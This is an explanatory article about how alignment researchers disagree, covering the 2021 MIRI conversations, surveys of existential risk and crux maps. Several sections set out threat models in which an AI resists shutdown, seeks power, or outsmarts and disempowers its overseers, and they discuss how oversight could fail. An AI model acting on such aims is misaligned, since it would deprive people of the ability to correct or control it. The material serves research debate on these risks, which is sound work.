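# What debates, surveys and maps of disagreement among AI alignment researchers have shown

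## The debates, the surveys and the maps

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals that its developers or users intend. In a 2022 discussion, one reader imagined a highly capable system assigned to run a steel factory at a profit. It might take over an iron mine, or a whole country, if that increased profits. Most people who work on alignment think failures on this scale are possible, but they disagree about how hard it will be to prevent them and which parts of the problem matter most.

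The dispute is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above. Authors define the required level differently. Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah, in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), count a system as AGI if it at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant cognitive tasks, whether or not it behaves like an agent with goals.

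In March 2022 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, compiled a list of questions that divide the field. The blog post *What is AI alignment about?* (2022) reproduces the list. The first question is how hard alignment is, and what kind of difficulty it presents. Bensinger offered two comparisons. One is writing a secure operating system that works on the first try, where a single unnoticed flaw can ruin everything. The other is the Manhattan Project, whose engineering and logistics took an enormous amount of work of a more familiar kind. The later questions cover which research could help, what the first AGI systems should do, how much secrecy the work needs, and who will build AGI.

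Researchers choose what to work on according to their answers. Someone who expects today's machine learning methods to lead to AGI has reason to study the safety of those methods, while a researcher who doubts it, or who thinks alignment needs a much deeper understanding of intelligence either way, may turn to foundational theory. In March 2022, Shah wrote that if he came to accept the model of AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI defends, "it would completely change what research I do", because he took that model to imply that his current work was useless.

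### The 2021 conversations

In the autumn of 2021 MIRI hosted a series of written chats in which researchers from several organizations argued with Yudkowsky about these questions. MIRI's index lists twelve logs, which run from 5 September to 27 November, and Yudkowsky takes part in all of them. His main opponent is Richard Ngo in the first part, which begins with the difficulty of alignment, and Paul Christiano in the second, which is about the pace of AI progress. The third part has a mixture of speakers. The index also includes companion essays, among them a fictional dialogue in which Yudkowsky attacks attempts to forecast AGI from biology, and a reply to it by Holden Karnofsky.

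The forum page *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* lists the employers of most of the speakers. Yudkowsky worked at MIRI, as did Nate Soares, its executive director. Shah was at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Carl Shulman was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Ajeya Cotra was at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of alignment research that Karnofsky helped to lead. Ngo had moved to OpenAI, where he worked on governance and forecasting after an earlier job as a research engineer at DeepMind, according to *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (Filan, 2022). Christiano was at the Alignment Research Center and had previously run OpenAI's team for aligning language models (Filan, 2021). Of the opponents of MIRI's view, several did alignment research for a living, and three (Shah, Ngo and Christiano) worked or had worked at DeepMind or OpenAI, two of the companies building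 advanced AI.

The chats took place on Discord, a messaging platform, in channels that MIRI had set up for them. Soares moderated the exchanges between Ngo and Yudkowsky. He and Ngo also wrote running summaries in shared documents, where other participants could reply, and MIRI published these with the chat. *2021 MIRI Conversations* names Bensinger as the editor who posted the logs, with Matthew Graves helping to format them. The editors corrected typos and a few confusing sentences, added paragraph breaks and links, moved some messages for clarity, and removed the names of people who did not want to appear, but they cut no other substantive content. Readers can therefore see false starts and misunderstandings that a polished exchange of essays would hide.

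They are also long. One reader cited the forum's count of 198,846 words and asked whether anyone would produce a summary. Bensinger replied that he did not plan to write one beyond the short notes in the index. He preferred that readers write partial summaries giving their own view of the arguments, including their objections.

MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter*, dated 1 March, announced that the last logs had come out the day before. A public question session followed on Wednesday 2 March on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the alignment discussion takes place. The opening post, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations*, named Yudkowsky, Ngo, Christiano, Soares and Shah as the people most interested in taking questions. Another announcement, *AI views and disagreements AMA*, said they would speak for themselves and not for DeepMind, OpenAI or anyone else. The session produced some of the most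 direct statements of how the participants understood their disagreement.

Yudkowsky had a similar debate in late 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, about whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, a possibility they called "foom". They wrote long series of posts on the blog Overcoming Bias, and James Miller and Shulman added guest posts. Hanson and Yudkowsky later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate eBook*, along with a transcript of a live debate from 2011. It took place in June at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, according to Dai and Crowley's reference page on the dispute, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Yudkowsky and Shulman both took part in the 2021 sessions, which took up the subject again. In the first session, Yudkowsky argued that GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had turned out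 to be more general than Hanson's position allowed.

### The terms they use

A *crux* is a question on which a different answer would change a person's conclusion. In the first session, Ngo suggested using an AGI to make progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would itself require an extreme degree of alignment, and sixteen minutes into the session Ngo wrote that the point seemed like a crux for him. He had just given the prospect of AIs doing most of the work as one reason he was more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

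Ngo had offered his suggestion as a candidate *pivotal act*, an action, probably made possible by AI, that prevents any later AI from destroying the world. Yudkowsky's usual example is to build self-replicating nanoscale machines and use them only to melt all GPUs, the chips on which most advanced AI runs. He uses the example to convey how powerful he thinks the act must be and how far outside ordinary politics it would lie. He does not propose to do it, and says he has another act in mind that would be easier to align.

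In these debates, Yudkowsky uses *consequentialism* to mean a process that searches over possible courses of events and outputs plans that score well, not the ethical theory. A chess program does this on a small scale, over positions on a board, but Yudkowsky is concerned with systems that search over events in the world. In MIRI's summary of his argument, every pivotal act that looks workable to him needs a powerful process of this kind, which is very dangerous by default.

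*Corrigibility* is an AI's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. A corrigible system stops when its operators tell it to, even halfway through a task, and does not look for ways around them. People also use the word more broadly. Cottier and Shah define a corrigible AI as one that tries to help its overseer and keeps improving its model of what the overseer wants, though they call this definition vague. In the question session, one reader said they were less sure what the word meant after reading some of the logs.

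*Generalization* is how a system behaves in situations unlike those it was trained on. Yudkowsky's example is a system that learns to drive red cars and will then be able to drive blue cars too, whether its designers want that or not, because the two tasks have so much in common. Much of the argument about alignment is about whether the intended goals would carry over to new situations as this ability does.

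In a *soft takeoff*, AI's effects grow gradually and visibly, while a *hard takeoff* is a sudden jump to decisive capability. According to MIRI's summary of the 2021 exchange, Christiano thought that systems such as GPT-3 were already essentially the right technology, and that steadily adding computing power over the coming decades would increase their impact fairly predictably. Yudkowsky thought that nobody yet knew how to build AGI, and that it would probably arrive as a surprise and then progress very rapidly to capabilities that could save or destroy the world.

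A *mainline* is the single detailed course of events that a forecaster treats as most likely. For example, a forecaster might expect a small company to stumble on AGI, governments to be unprepared, and the company to have only a few months to act, all together, and answer other questions about the future from that same story. Christiano, however, wrote in *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* that he has a broad distribution over possible worlds and does not think "mainline" is usually a good concept for describing such a distribution.

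### What each kind of exercise can show

Debates bring out the reasons for people's views. A questionnaire would have recorded only that Ngo was less pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and would have missed his crux. In a live exchange, one person can also ask what the other means, reject the answer and try a different question, as often happens in the logs.

But a debate involves few people, and these were not systematically sampled. MIRI hosted the conversations, and one of its researchers was in every log. The space given to an argument also doesn't show how much weight its author puts on it. Yudkowsky wrote in a note at the head of the first log that the points he makes in conversation depend on where the other person gets stuck. In earlier years he often had to argue that superintelligence was possible at all, while more recent opponents granted that and got stuck elsewhere. He therefore asked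 readers not to describe any one argument as his main one, but to report what he had said in reply to whom. He also thought that he sometimes looked evasive in the early sessions, because he had come with points to make and Ngo had come with questions. His request about the arguments is fair, but if none of them is the main one, it is hard to know how much a successful objection to any of them should count.

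A survey can show how opinion is spread and, unlike a debate, can test whether people in the field have misjudged their colleagues' views. In May 2021 Bensinger sent two questions to about 117 researchers at six organizations and received 44 responses, which he published in *Existential risk from AI survey results*. The first question asked how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. Bensinger had earlier guessed that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organizations would give more than a 10% chance to a claim close to the first question. Among the 19 respondents who best fitted that description, 58% did, though this is a small group.

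Surveys provide less information about people's reasons, and their results depend a good deal on how the question is worded. One respondent answered 15% to the first question but explained that the answer would have been about 30% under another reading of "technical AI safety research". At around the same time, a second team surveyed 75 people about *existential catastrophe*, meaning the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Their median was 10%, compared with 30% on Bensinger's second question, even though their definition also covered deliberate misuse of AI and so should have produced the higher figure.

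Several differences might explain the gap. Bensinger let people write any number, while the second team offered a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers look normal. MIRI staff made up about 19% of the respondents who named an employer in Bensinger's survey and about 2% in the other. Some of Bensinger's respondents may also have known that he thought the risk was high. Nobody has established how much each difference contributed, so a single median from a survey of this size deserves little trust.

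A larger survey has a similar recruitment problem. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reported the answers of about 125 alignment researchers. The company AE Studio recruited them almost entirely by posting a form on LessWrong and the effective altruism movement's forum, and it promised a $40 donation for each eligible response. The respondents were therefore forum readers who chose to take part. Usefully, the form asked them both what they believed and what they thought the community believed.

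A *crux map* is a diagram or list that shows which disputed questions bear on which conclusions. Cottier and Shah drew one in 2019, with boxes for hypotheses and arrows between them, so that readers can follow the consequences of answering yes or no. Someone who expects AI to advance in a sudden jump has less reason to rely on correcting mistakes along the way. This structure is hard to extract from 200,000 words of chat. The arrows stand for evidence and loose connections, and Cottier and Shah warn readers not to treat them as logical implications.

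A map also cannot show how many people hold a view, or how firmly, and its contents depend on what its makers think is in dispute. Cottier and Shah left out premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community, such as the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. A sceptic who rejects one of those premises will not find the disagreement on the diagram. One commenter noticed that the hypotheses also leave out whether AI developers will be careful without outside pressure, which plainly affects the risk. Bensinger's 2022 list does include questions about companies and governments, but it has no arrows, so the reader has to work out how one answer affects another.

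| Exercise | Date | Method | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky debate | Late 2008; live debate June 2011 | Blog posts, then a debate in person | 2, plus 2 guest authors |
| Cottier and Shah diagram | 2019 | Hypotheses joined by arrows | 2 authors, with comments from 8 others |
| Bensinger's survey, *Existential risk from AI survey results* | May 2021 | Two questions, free choice of probability | 44 of about 117 |
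| Second survey on existential catastrophe | 2021 | Multiple-choice probabilities | 75 |
| 2021 conversations, hosted by MIRI | September to November 2021 | Discord chats, published as 12 logs | At least 11 |
| Question session, *Late 2021 MIRI Conversations* | 2 March 2022 | Written questions and replies on LessWrong | 5 invited researchers, plus readers |
| Bensinger's list, in *What is AI alignment about?* | March 2022 | Disputed questions under 5 headings | 1 compiler |
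| AE Studio survey, Berg and colleagues | 2024 | Online form with five-point scales | About 125 |

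## The opposing cases on how hard alignment is

In the first session of their debate, on 5 September 2021, Yudkowsky told Ngo he thought alignment was "really actually quite extremely difficult". Ngo agreed that it would be very hard for humans to align AIs of arbitrary capability, but he doubted that they would have to. He also thought that, on some of the most important questions, the previous ten years of AI research suggested an easier problem. He had no particular method in mind and was unsure how hard the problem would turn out to be, and he spent much of the debate probing why Yudkowsky was so much surer.

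### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky starts just after somebody builds AGI. He assumes that developers can scale it up to dangerously superhuman levels, and that a system scaled that far destroys the world unless someone has aligned it. In his best case, where people have already overcome many of the social obstacles, only a handful of groups have AGI for three months to two years. Those groups can refrain from scaling it that far, but somebody will do it once too many others have the code.

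Yudkowsky told Ngo that cranking up an AGI meant running it with larger bounds on its loops and over more GPUs. This was part of why he thought AGI would probably not look exactly like GPT-3. An operator can make MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, search further ahead by giving it more computation, but GPT-3 has no such setting. Yudkowsky expected less than five years between AI of roughly human ability and AI that would destroy the world if someone cranked it up, though he held this less firmly than some of his other claims.

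Restraint by the leading groups therefore gains only a little time, and someone has to use that time for a pivotal act. Yudkowsky infers that people could not perform this act without a superintelligence, because if they could, they could start today, and he knows of no such act. The developers must then find the least dangerous act that is still strong enough, and align an AI well enough to perform it without killing everybody.

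Yudkowsky argues that an AI that strong is dangerous because of what he calls consequentialism. The system searches for an output, such as a plan, whose result in the world scores high under some rule. The rule may be very simple, such as a count of paperclips. But the result depends on everything that physics, markets and other people do in response, so an output that scores well may have to be very complicated. Yudkowsky used this to explain why rulebooks are so much clumsier than people. To match a person who watches events and works out what to do, a rulebook would need an unmanageable number of rules of the form "if you observe this, do that".

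The danger, he argued, comes from the strength of the search, regardless of what is searching. He has asked people to imagine, instead of a mind, a malfunctioning time machine that emits whichever outputs will lead to more paperclips later. Nobody would say the machine has ambitions, but it will emit instructions for nanomachines that kill the programmers if those nanomachines would lead to more paperclips. Whether they would is a fact about the world. A superintelligence is much weaker than this machine, since it cannot, for instance, pick winning lottery numbers. Still, anyone who can see a way to get more paperclips should expect a superintelligence to find that way or a better one.

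The search also doesn't have to be visible inside the system. Ngo asked where in a cat's brain the consequentialism happens when the cat catches a mouse. Yudkowsky answered that it is spread over the cat's history. When the cat misses a mouse, small parts of its brain change. Because of how they were shaped, those parts later produce responses that all favor catching mice, without any obvious search. Someone who inspected every neuron for a planner could easily find none and wrongly conclude that the cat's behavior involves no consequentialism.

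Yudkowsky then had to explain why training would produce such a system. Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which adjusts a network in small steps to improve its score on a task. Hard tasks contain many subproblems, and he argued that this kind of process will usually find one set of overlapping patterns that handles them all before it finds a separate solution for each, and that such patterns also work outside the original task. His main example is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who were good at chipping flint handaxes and outwitting rivals, and the genes it favored later made nuclear power plants possible, although nothing on the savannah selected for nuclear engineering. He suspected that larger versions of GPT-3 would not get this far and that some other design would end the world first, but he said he could be wrong.

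Selecting a system for impressive results doesn't determine its aims. Yudkowsky told Ngo that if you optimize very hard for one thing, you get things that went along with it in training. But most aims give a capable planner the same reasons to keep running and gain power, since it can do little for any aim once it is switched off. Researchers call staying on and gaining power *convergent instrumental goals*. People who might switch the system off, or who control resources it could use, are obstacles to these goals, so on this argument human extinction is the default result.

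Yudkowsky expects alignment techniques to fall far short by default, but he does not think this is inevitable. When Ngo wrote in a summary that the techniques "will not be good enough", Yudkowsky objected that this was "literally declaring for lying down and dying". They settled on wording that called the techniques very far from adequate on the current trajectory. Yudkowsky put the shortfall at well over an order of magnitude and blamed it on what people seemed to be doing. He said that his model of intelligence rules out very little, and that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing the simple methods that really work, people could even build a superintelligence that thinks two plus two is five. He compared those methods to the ReLU, a simple mathematical function that neural network researchers adopted decades after the more elaborate sigmoid. Today's researchers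 do not have the textbook, and he doubts they have time to write it. He also thinks they cannot learn by trial and error in the dangerous range, where one mistake would kill everyone.

MIRI's index summarizes his view of the prospects that September. He thought success would require his model to be wrong in some favorable way, which he called a "miracle", and that no single miracle was likely enough to plan around. He recommended work that would help in many scenarios, such as building the capacity to run large alignment experiments in private.

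### Soares's laser analogy

On 12 September Soares added notes to the log of Ngo and Yudkowsky's discussion because he was not convinced that Yudkowsky's points about consequentialism had come across. He began by considering plans apart from the minds that make them. His example was a plan for gaining wealth and acclaim by founding a company in Silicon Valley. Most such plans fail, but this one would succeed virtually every time anyone carried it out. It would have to include general methods for spotting and responding to competitors, perhaps even superhumanly good ways of finding and exploiting a rival's psychological weaknesses. Soares argued that such a plan is frightening wherever it came from, because the methods it needs for correcting course around obstacles could also serve a quite different goal.

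Soares contrasted this with what GPT-3 would write if forced to produce a detailed plan for saving the world. He expected that plan to ignore circumstances, require impossible actions, and include steps that undid one another. In his simplest example, a plan calls for trading five oranges for two apples and then the two apples for four oranges, which leaves anyone who follows it an orange short. A plan without such loops looks as if a single coherent preference governed it, and he cited various mathematical theorems that make this connection in different ways.

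Yudkowsky had already compared the steps of a coherent line of thought to photons in a laser, which each behave locally but all end up pointed the same way. Soares borrowed the image and said that plans that work are plans that "lase". But the theorems don't determine what goal a plan serves. A reader can infer that the parts of a plan work together if it is clever enough to force history into a narrow range of outcomes, but not what goal they serve.

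In the analogy, a laser that must hit a small, distant target needs some way to refocus in fog and change direction when it meets mirrors. Shutting an AI down is like fog scattering the beam, and changing what it plans for is like a mirror sending the beam elsewhere. Developers who want a corrigible AI therefore want a plan that gets past almost any obstacle but still yields when they themselves shut the AI down or change its goal. Soares called such a plan "a very unnatural sort of object".

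He allowed that someone who really understood minds could design one whose plans always failed in one chosen respect. But ordinary training tends to make a system's plans coherent, just as it tends to make its beliefs true, so the designer would have to work against that tendency.

Yudkowsky replied "GOOD ANALOGY" and said it conveyed to him why corrigibility is moderately strongly contrary to powerful planning, not just a separate property. Developers could add a separate property to a good planner and expect it to stay, but if corrigibility conflicts with planning, the pressure that makes the planner better also works against corrigibility.

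Yudkowsky also had a practical reason. At a workshop, a roomful of people had spent several days on increasingly complicated descriptions of a system that would let its operators shut it down without steering them into doing so, and every proposal failed. He dismissed the solutions that researchers outside MIRI sometimes publish as ideas his colleagues had already rejected because they would not scale to powerful agents. In November he gave a mocking example in which researchers take a system that cannot imagine anything it has not experienced, never update it on shutdowns, and then report that it did not learn to avoid them. However, one group's failed search is fairly weak evidence that the problem has no good answer, and Yudkowsky's remarks about the future textbook allow that there may be one.

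Soares guessed that Ngo might accept all this and conclude that people should save the world without lasers, a possibility discussed at length in the debate.

### Shah's summary and Yudkowsky's corrections

On 6 November Shah emailed Ngo and Yudkowsky a draft summary of the debate for his Alignment Newsletter and asked them to check it. The draft followed much the same steps, from improving AI to a pivotal act or a catastrophe, then to consequentialist planning, and finally to a training process that does not settle the AI's goals. It added that none of the methods people had suggested seemed to avert this outcome. Shah and Yudkowsky discussed the draft's wording in detail in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures*.

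Shah had written that we should expect an existential catastrophe "unless we find a way to constrain the goals towards which plans are aimed". Yudkowsky struck out the condition. He said he does not think in those terms and does not go around "randomly slicing away huge sections of the solution space". He would accept saying that we should expect catastrophe by default. Shah replied that something like the claim about unconstrained goals still seemed crucial to the argument, and asked what Yudkowsky would say instead. The question was fair, because without that claim the argument would show only that future AI will be powerful.

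Yudkowsky also objected to the draft's statement that a plan could cause extinction even if no agent specifically wanted the plan's goal. He replied that he would never put it that way, and that if somebody got stuck on the word "agent" he would try to carry on without it. His time machine example illustrates this, since the machine is dangerous whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

Shah described Yudkowsky as calling it plausible but unlikely that a narrow AI could do better alignment research than humans. Yudkowsky replied that it was "just not plausible". Shah explained that he had taken the word "plausible" from Yudkowsky, who had described something similar as one of the more plausible miracles.

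More generally, Yudkowsky did not want anyone to call this his main argument, so Shah asked what role it played in his thinking. It might be one of several independent arguments, so that refuting it would hardly change Yudkowsky's overall view. It might be his central argument with the emphasis adapted for Ngo, in which case a refutation would matter a lot. Or it might be something he rarely thought about that had somehow become the topic. Shah thought the answer would help him and his readers follow the debate.

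### Ngo's case for bounded tasks

Ngo had spent most of the debate questioning Yudkowsky, so on September 25 he wrote up some of his own beliefs, and the other participants added comments. He began with AI's past grand challenges. People once regarded chess as the pinnacle of human reasoning, he wrote, but an algorithm that is essentially useless for real-world tasks solved it. Go needed more flexible learning, but the programs that beat human players were still far from generalizing to other tasks. He said the same of StarCraft, DOTA and protein folding. He expected the pattern to continue until AIs were superhuman at proving theorems, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

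Yudkowsky replied that he was "pretty fine" with an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, an open problem in mathematics, before the world ends. He was not fine with an AI that designs nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem that also opens a path to a pivotal act.

Yudkowsky had described GPT-3 as a memorizer of shallow patterns, but Ngo saw a continuous spectrum between memorizing patterns and general intelligence. He argued that to memorize more patterns, a system has to understand them more abstractly and infer some parts from others, and that when the patterns come from the real world, it gradually builds a model of that world. Ngo thought this fitted the success of deep learning better than Yudkowsky's view did. He admitted that he was arguing after the fact, since he had been closer to Yudkowsky's position before the GPT models appeared. Yudkowsky accepted the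 point about memorizing and abstraction but denied that it showed GPT-like designs could keep going until they reached human depth.

The gap between humans and chimpanzees is the obvious counterexample to a smooth spectrum, and Ngo tried to explain it without any great change in how brains work. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and the two lineages separated fairly recently. He said that humans have bigger brains, have a range of small adaptations that make them much better at learning from others (such as infants' attention to language), and grow up in a rich culture. He claimed that most of the gap exists because chimpanzees lack those small adaptations, so their general intelligence is not directed at economically valuable skills. AIs learn from human culture from the start of their training, so he did not expect culture to give later systems a similar sudden gain.

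Ngo predicted from this that chimpanzees with human adaptations for learning and cooperation, raised in an equally rich culture, could do a range of jobs, mostly manual labor. He also predicted that a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence, but as well adapted to abstract reasoning as chimpanzees are to physical survival, would do science better than humans. The important prediction for AI was that a system trained only to answer questions, and as good at that as a human, would find many real-world tasks about as hard as a chimpanzee would find science, and much harder than an adult human finds reasoning about a new subject.

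Beth Barnes, another participant, did not find this intuitive, because predicting the world and influencing it seemed to her much more alike than surviving among chimpanzees and doing science. Shulman suggested there might be other sources of sudden gains. If an AI makes fewer errors at each step, its ability to complete long chains of reasoning may rise much faster than its error rate falls. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a hundred steps without a mistake about 37% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time does so about 90% of the time.

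Ngo's positive proposal concerned how developers train AI. He expected three kinds of training to contribute to AGI:

- *Self-supervised training*, in which a system learns from existing material such as text, code and video.
- *Task-based reinforcement learning*, in which an agent earns rewards for doing well on bounded tasks, probably through human feedback.
- *Open-ended reinforcement learning*, in which an agent earns rewards for achieving long-term goals in rich environments.

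Most of his probability of catastrophe came from AGIs trained mainly in the open-ended way. He thought that danger was a long way off, because feedback on long-term goals in the real world arrives very slowly and rich artificial environments would be hard to build. He expected that AIs trained on bounded tasks would have changed the strategic situation a great deal by then. He hoped to make training on bounded tasks more powerful with *iterated amplification*, Christiano's idea of combining weaker AI agents into a stronger system and repeating the process.

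Yudkowsky agreed with a version of this, but said that all the benefit came from the tasks being bounded. He was indifferent to the human feedback and thought iterated amplification was unlikely to exist before the world ends. He also doubted that artificial environments would hold developers back, since posing a hard problem is usually easier than solving one.

Ngo also thought that governments might help. He ranked past efforts by how much competent power they had required and made some guesses, which he called "wild speculations":

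| What the US and China would do | Past effort of comparable size, on Ngo's guess |
|---|---|
| Stop every other country from becoming a leader in AI | Banning chemical and biological weapons |
| Enforce a ban on AIs above a certain level of autonomy | The fight against climate change |
| Start a joint AGI project in good faith | Project Apollo |

Yudkowsky called the comparison with the weapons bans "wholly false". He argued that people hated chemical weapons and nobody made much money from the means of making them, whereas AI is profitable. He said that stopping other countries from developing it would take an effort closer to that of the First World War, including credible threats of military action against former allies. Shulman agreed that a ban on AI would be much harder than one on chemical weapons, and added that the Soviet Union had built the largest biological weapons program in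 history after agreeing to ban such weapons.

But Shulman also noted that the most advanced chips all came from a single supply chain, which would make AI easier to control if it needed far more computing power than it used in 2021. Yudkowsky came somewhat closer to Shulman's view, allowing that an effort on the scale of the First World War, rather than the Second, might be enough until other countries copied the supply chain. They agreed that if ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the essential lithography machines, disappeared, the world would probably need more than two years but no more than ten to replace it.

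Ngo expected governments and wider society to put about as much competent effort into reducing AI risk as they had into fighting COVID. He thought it plausible but not likely that they would match their effort on climate change. He was hopeful partly because the case for alignment would grow stronger as people found more compelling examples of AI going wrong. On reflection, though, he decided that his proposed measures required too much to justify his initial optimism about governance. He found Yudkowsky's arguments about consequentialism less convincing than he had expected, but still came away thinking that AI risk was higher than he had believed.

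### Shah's three reasons for relative optimism

Shah accepted more of Yudkowsky's argument than Ngo did, but his summary in Shah and Yudkowsky gives three reasons why he remained more hopeful than Yudkowsky.

Shah thought that many approaches which do not solve the problem still raise the level of intelligence at which it becomes fatal. For example, a system that only states plans and leaves people to carry them out could cause extinction only if its plans were too complicated for those people to realize where they led, and less capable systems could not produce such plans. He therefore gave a "non-trivial" probability to measures of this kind working up to the level of intelligence needed for a pivotal act. The argument does not require a method that works for every possible AI, but it does require that AI become useful enough at a lower level of intelligence than the one at which the safeguards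 fail. Yudkowsky denies this.

Shah also thought that consequentialist reasoning is frightening only if it is aimed at a bad goal. He saw a non-trivial chance that AI systems would end up with goals good enough to avoid an existential catastrophe, even without much work on alignment. He disagreed with Yudkowsky on this point, and Soares's laser analogy does not settle it, because it leaves open whether a coherent plan will have an acceptable goal.

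Finally, he expected people to coordinate to some extent to avoid the riskiest actions. He did not develop this point in the summary, and Ngo's difficulties with governance suggest that it may be the weakest of the three.

These reasons rested on a different view of progress. Shah expected a system's heuristics to become gradually less shallow until they produced the plans that Yudkowsky calls consequentialist, and he took Yudkowsky to expect a sharper change in kind. Yudkowsky had also accused optimists of avoiding concrete plans. Shah answered that stories of doom were also vague about how someone built the superintelligence and why its goals were bad enough to cause extinction, though what it would do afterwards seemed clear enough to him.

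### Christiano on oversight and how it fails

Christiano's case is mainly about whether people can supervise the systems they train. In the question session of March 2022, a reader asked what happens when alignment methods that worked on weaker systems fail on stronger ones. Christiano answered that such methods typically work until the system can overpower or outsmart the process that oversees it. Training mostly constrains what the AI does until then, but very little constrains it once it has effectively disempowered humans.

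He was skeptical of near misses, in which an AI absorbs part of human values and produces a flawed but recognizable version of what people wanted. He thought it more likely that the AI would drift in directions hard to predict from its training, leaving the universe with little connection to anything people directly care about. He still thought it fairly plausible that the results would be acceptable. Shah broadly agreed, and referred to the roles that Christiano saw for kindness and cooperation.

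If methods fail in this way, developers can gain safety by making the overseers stronger. Christiano has described a simplified version of how that might work, in which developers train a planning AI by having other AIs evaluate a random sample of its decisions. Suppose the evaluation is good enough that the planner can expect a low reward whenever it does something it knows people would reject on reflection. The rewards then rank actions by how good they are, and gradient descent selects a planner that tries to take good actions. This depends on the evaluation staying good enough as the planner improves.

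In an exchange that MIRI published, Christiano explained how he hoped to gain capability without losing control. He would start with weaker agents that do no dangerous optimization internally, combine them in a way that improves capability without introducing such optimization, and repeat the process. He thought misalignment comes from specific optimization pressures, which designers can try to keep out at each stage. He did not claim that a system made of aligned parts is automatically aligned. The objection was that a great many agents, none of them very bright, could hardly add up to powerful understanding unless together they were running AGI code that they did not understand.

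Christiano does not assume that oversight will be easy. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he described a world that becomes hard for people to follow because so many AI systems operate in it. These systems think very quickly and have seen far more data about their own domains than any human has. At present, a person who puts an AI to work often has to understand it quite well. He thought developers might automate that work too, leaving fewer people in a position to notice that something had gone wrong.

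In the question session, one of the invited researchers also hoped for an alternative to a dramatic pivotal act, a way of building AI in which alignment takes few resources compared with making the system capable. Everyone would then use it, and regulation would stop any stragglers who could still build something dangerous. The researcher expected Yudkowsky to reply that this is itself a pivotal act, achieved by "magical low-cost alignment" that will not arrive before everyone dies. If so, the disagreement is mainly about whether such a method can exist in time and whether people would be sensible enough to adopt it, and less about whether the world needs a pivotal act.

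### What they all grant

Shah began his case for optimism by declaring his "violent agreement" that consequentialist reasoning is a major danger. He also agreed that high-impact plans require it and that people will eventually build AI systems that produce such plans. Ngo accepted Yudkowsky's explanation of why consequentialism is useful in a complicated world. He also agreed that, at the limit of advanced capabilities, one has to reason mainly from the work a system does and can say little about how it does it. In his scheme for combining weaker agents, Christiano assumes that some kinds of internal optimization are dangerous. In his article on takeoff speeds, which Yudkowsky criticized in the log of their discussion, Christiano wrote that their main disagreement is not about what happens once a superintelligent AI exists.

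Yudkowsky made concessions too. When Ngo observed that existing systems outperform humans at quite a few tasks without searching generally enough to even try to take over the world, Yudkowsky answered, "Indubitably and indeed, this is so." He also allowed that an AI might achieve superhuman theorem-proving by fairly shallow means. Shah conceded that if he came to share Yudkowsky's beliefs about how hard alignment is, and nobody had already arranged a way to avoid a race, it "seems like we're in trouble".

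## Whether AI weak enough to be safe can do the decisive work

In his draft summary of the debate, Shah wrote that he wished Ngo and Yudkowsky had discussed more whether a narrow AI can do better alignment research than people. He called this a major crux and said his hopes for partial safeguards came from his intuition about it. If a system too weak to threaten anyone can work out how to align stronger ones, people never have to align a dangerous system without help.

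The draft in Shah and Yudkowsky lists four proposals Ngo had made for getting decisive help from AI at low risk. Ngo asked for some changes. He disliked the term "narrow AI" because he meant any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including a general system that only answers questions. He pointed out that humans are general intelligences too. He said Yudkowsky was talking about a level of general intelligence that leads to destruction, while he himself was talking about what people could do with systems below it.

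### Limited AI that helps with alignment research

Ngo argued that evolution shaped human brains to seek power but hardly at all to do science. He concluded that an AI as good as Einstein at science should be much easier to build than one equally good at taking over the world. He also thought that training a system to answer questions would not give it lasting motives or long-term memory, because it would have little use for them. He therefore expected AI to become far better than humans at understanding the world before it became far better than them at seeking power, and he wanted to use the time in between for alignment research.

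Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought an AGI at the level of a village idiot, trained only on subjects like mathematics, would probably not destroy the world, though he worried more about one at Einstein's level. He also said he would switch to theorem-proving at once if a proof could save everyone. In Ngo and Yudkowsky, he imagined aliens who promise an aligned superintelligence in return for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a problem in number theory. He thought a shallow mind with an enormous memory and a deep search might be able to produce that proof.

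Yudkowsky thought alignment research was a very different task from proving theorems. A computer can check a formal proof, but people have to understand and judge a scientific result. An AI scientist also has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. If it designs experiments, it has to plan, because it needs a set-up whose results will distinguish between hypotheses. Yudkowsky granted that an AI restricted to data from a particle collider it had neither built nor run would be safer than an active scientist, but he knew of no way to save the world with one. He also expected that an AI that solved alignment would need two especially dangerous skills, writing AI code and modeling human psychology in great detail. He would rather have a superintelligence design nanomachines, though he still considered that lethally dangerous.

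Ngo replied that the ability to affect the world comes in degrees. He described an agent trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. It analyzes the data very well but forgets what it is doing after a week or a month, because nobody trained it to remember for that long. Yudkowsky counted a short attention span among the obvious precautions, but warned that the system could still pick up traces of earlier events from whatever it has access to. He recalled that Transformer-XL, a language model, was trained on passages of roughly 380 tokens (words or pieces of words) but could handle about 4,000.

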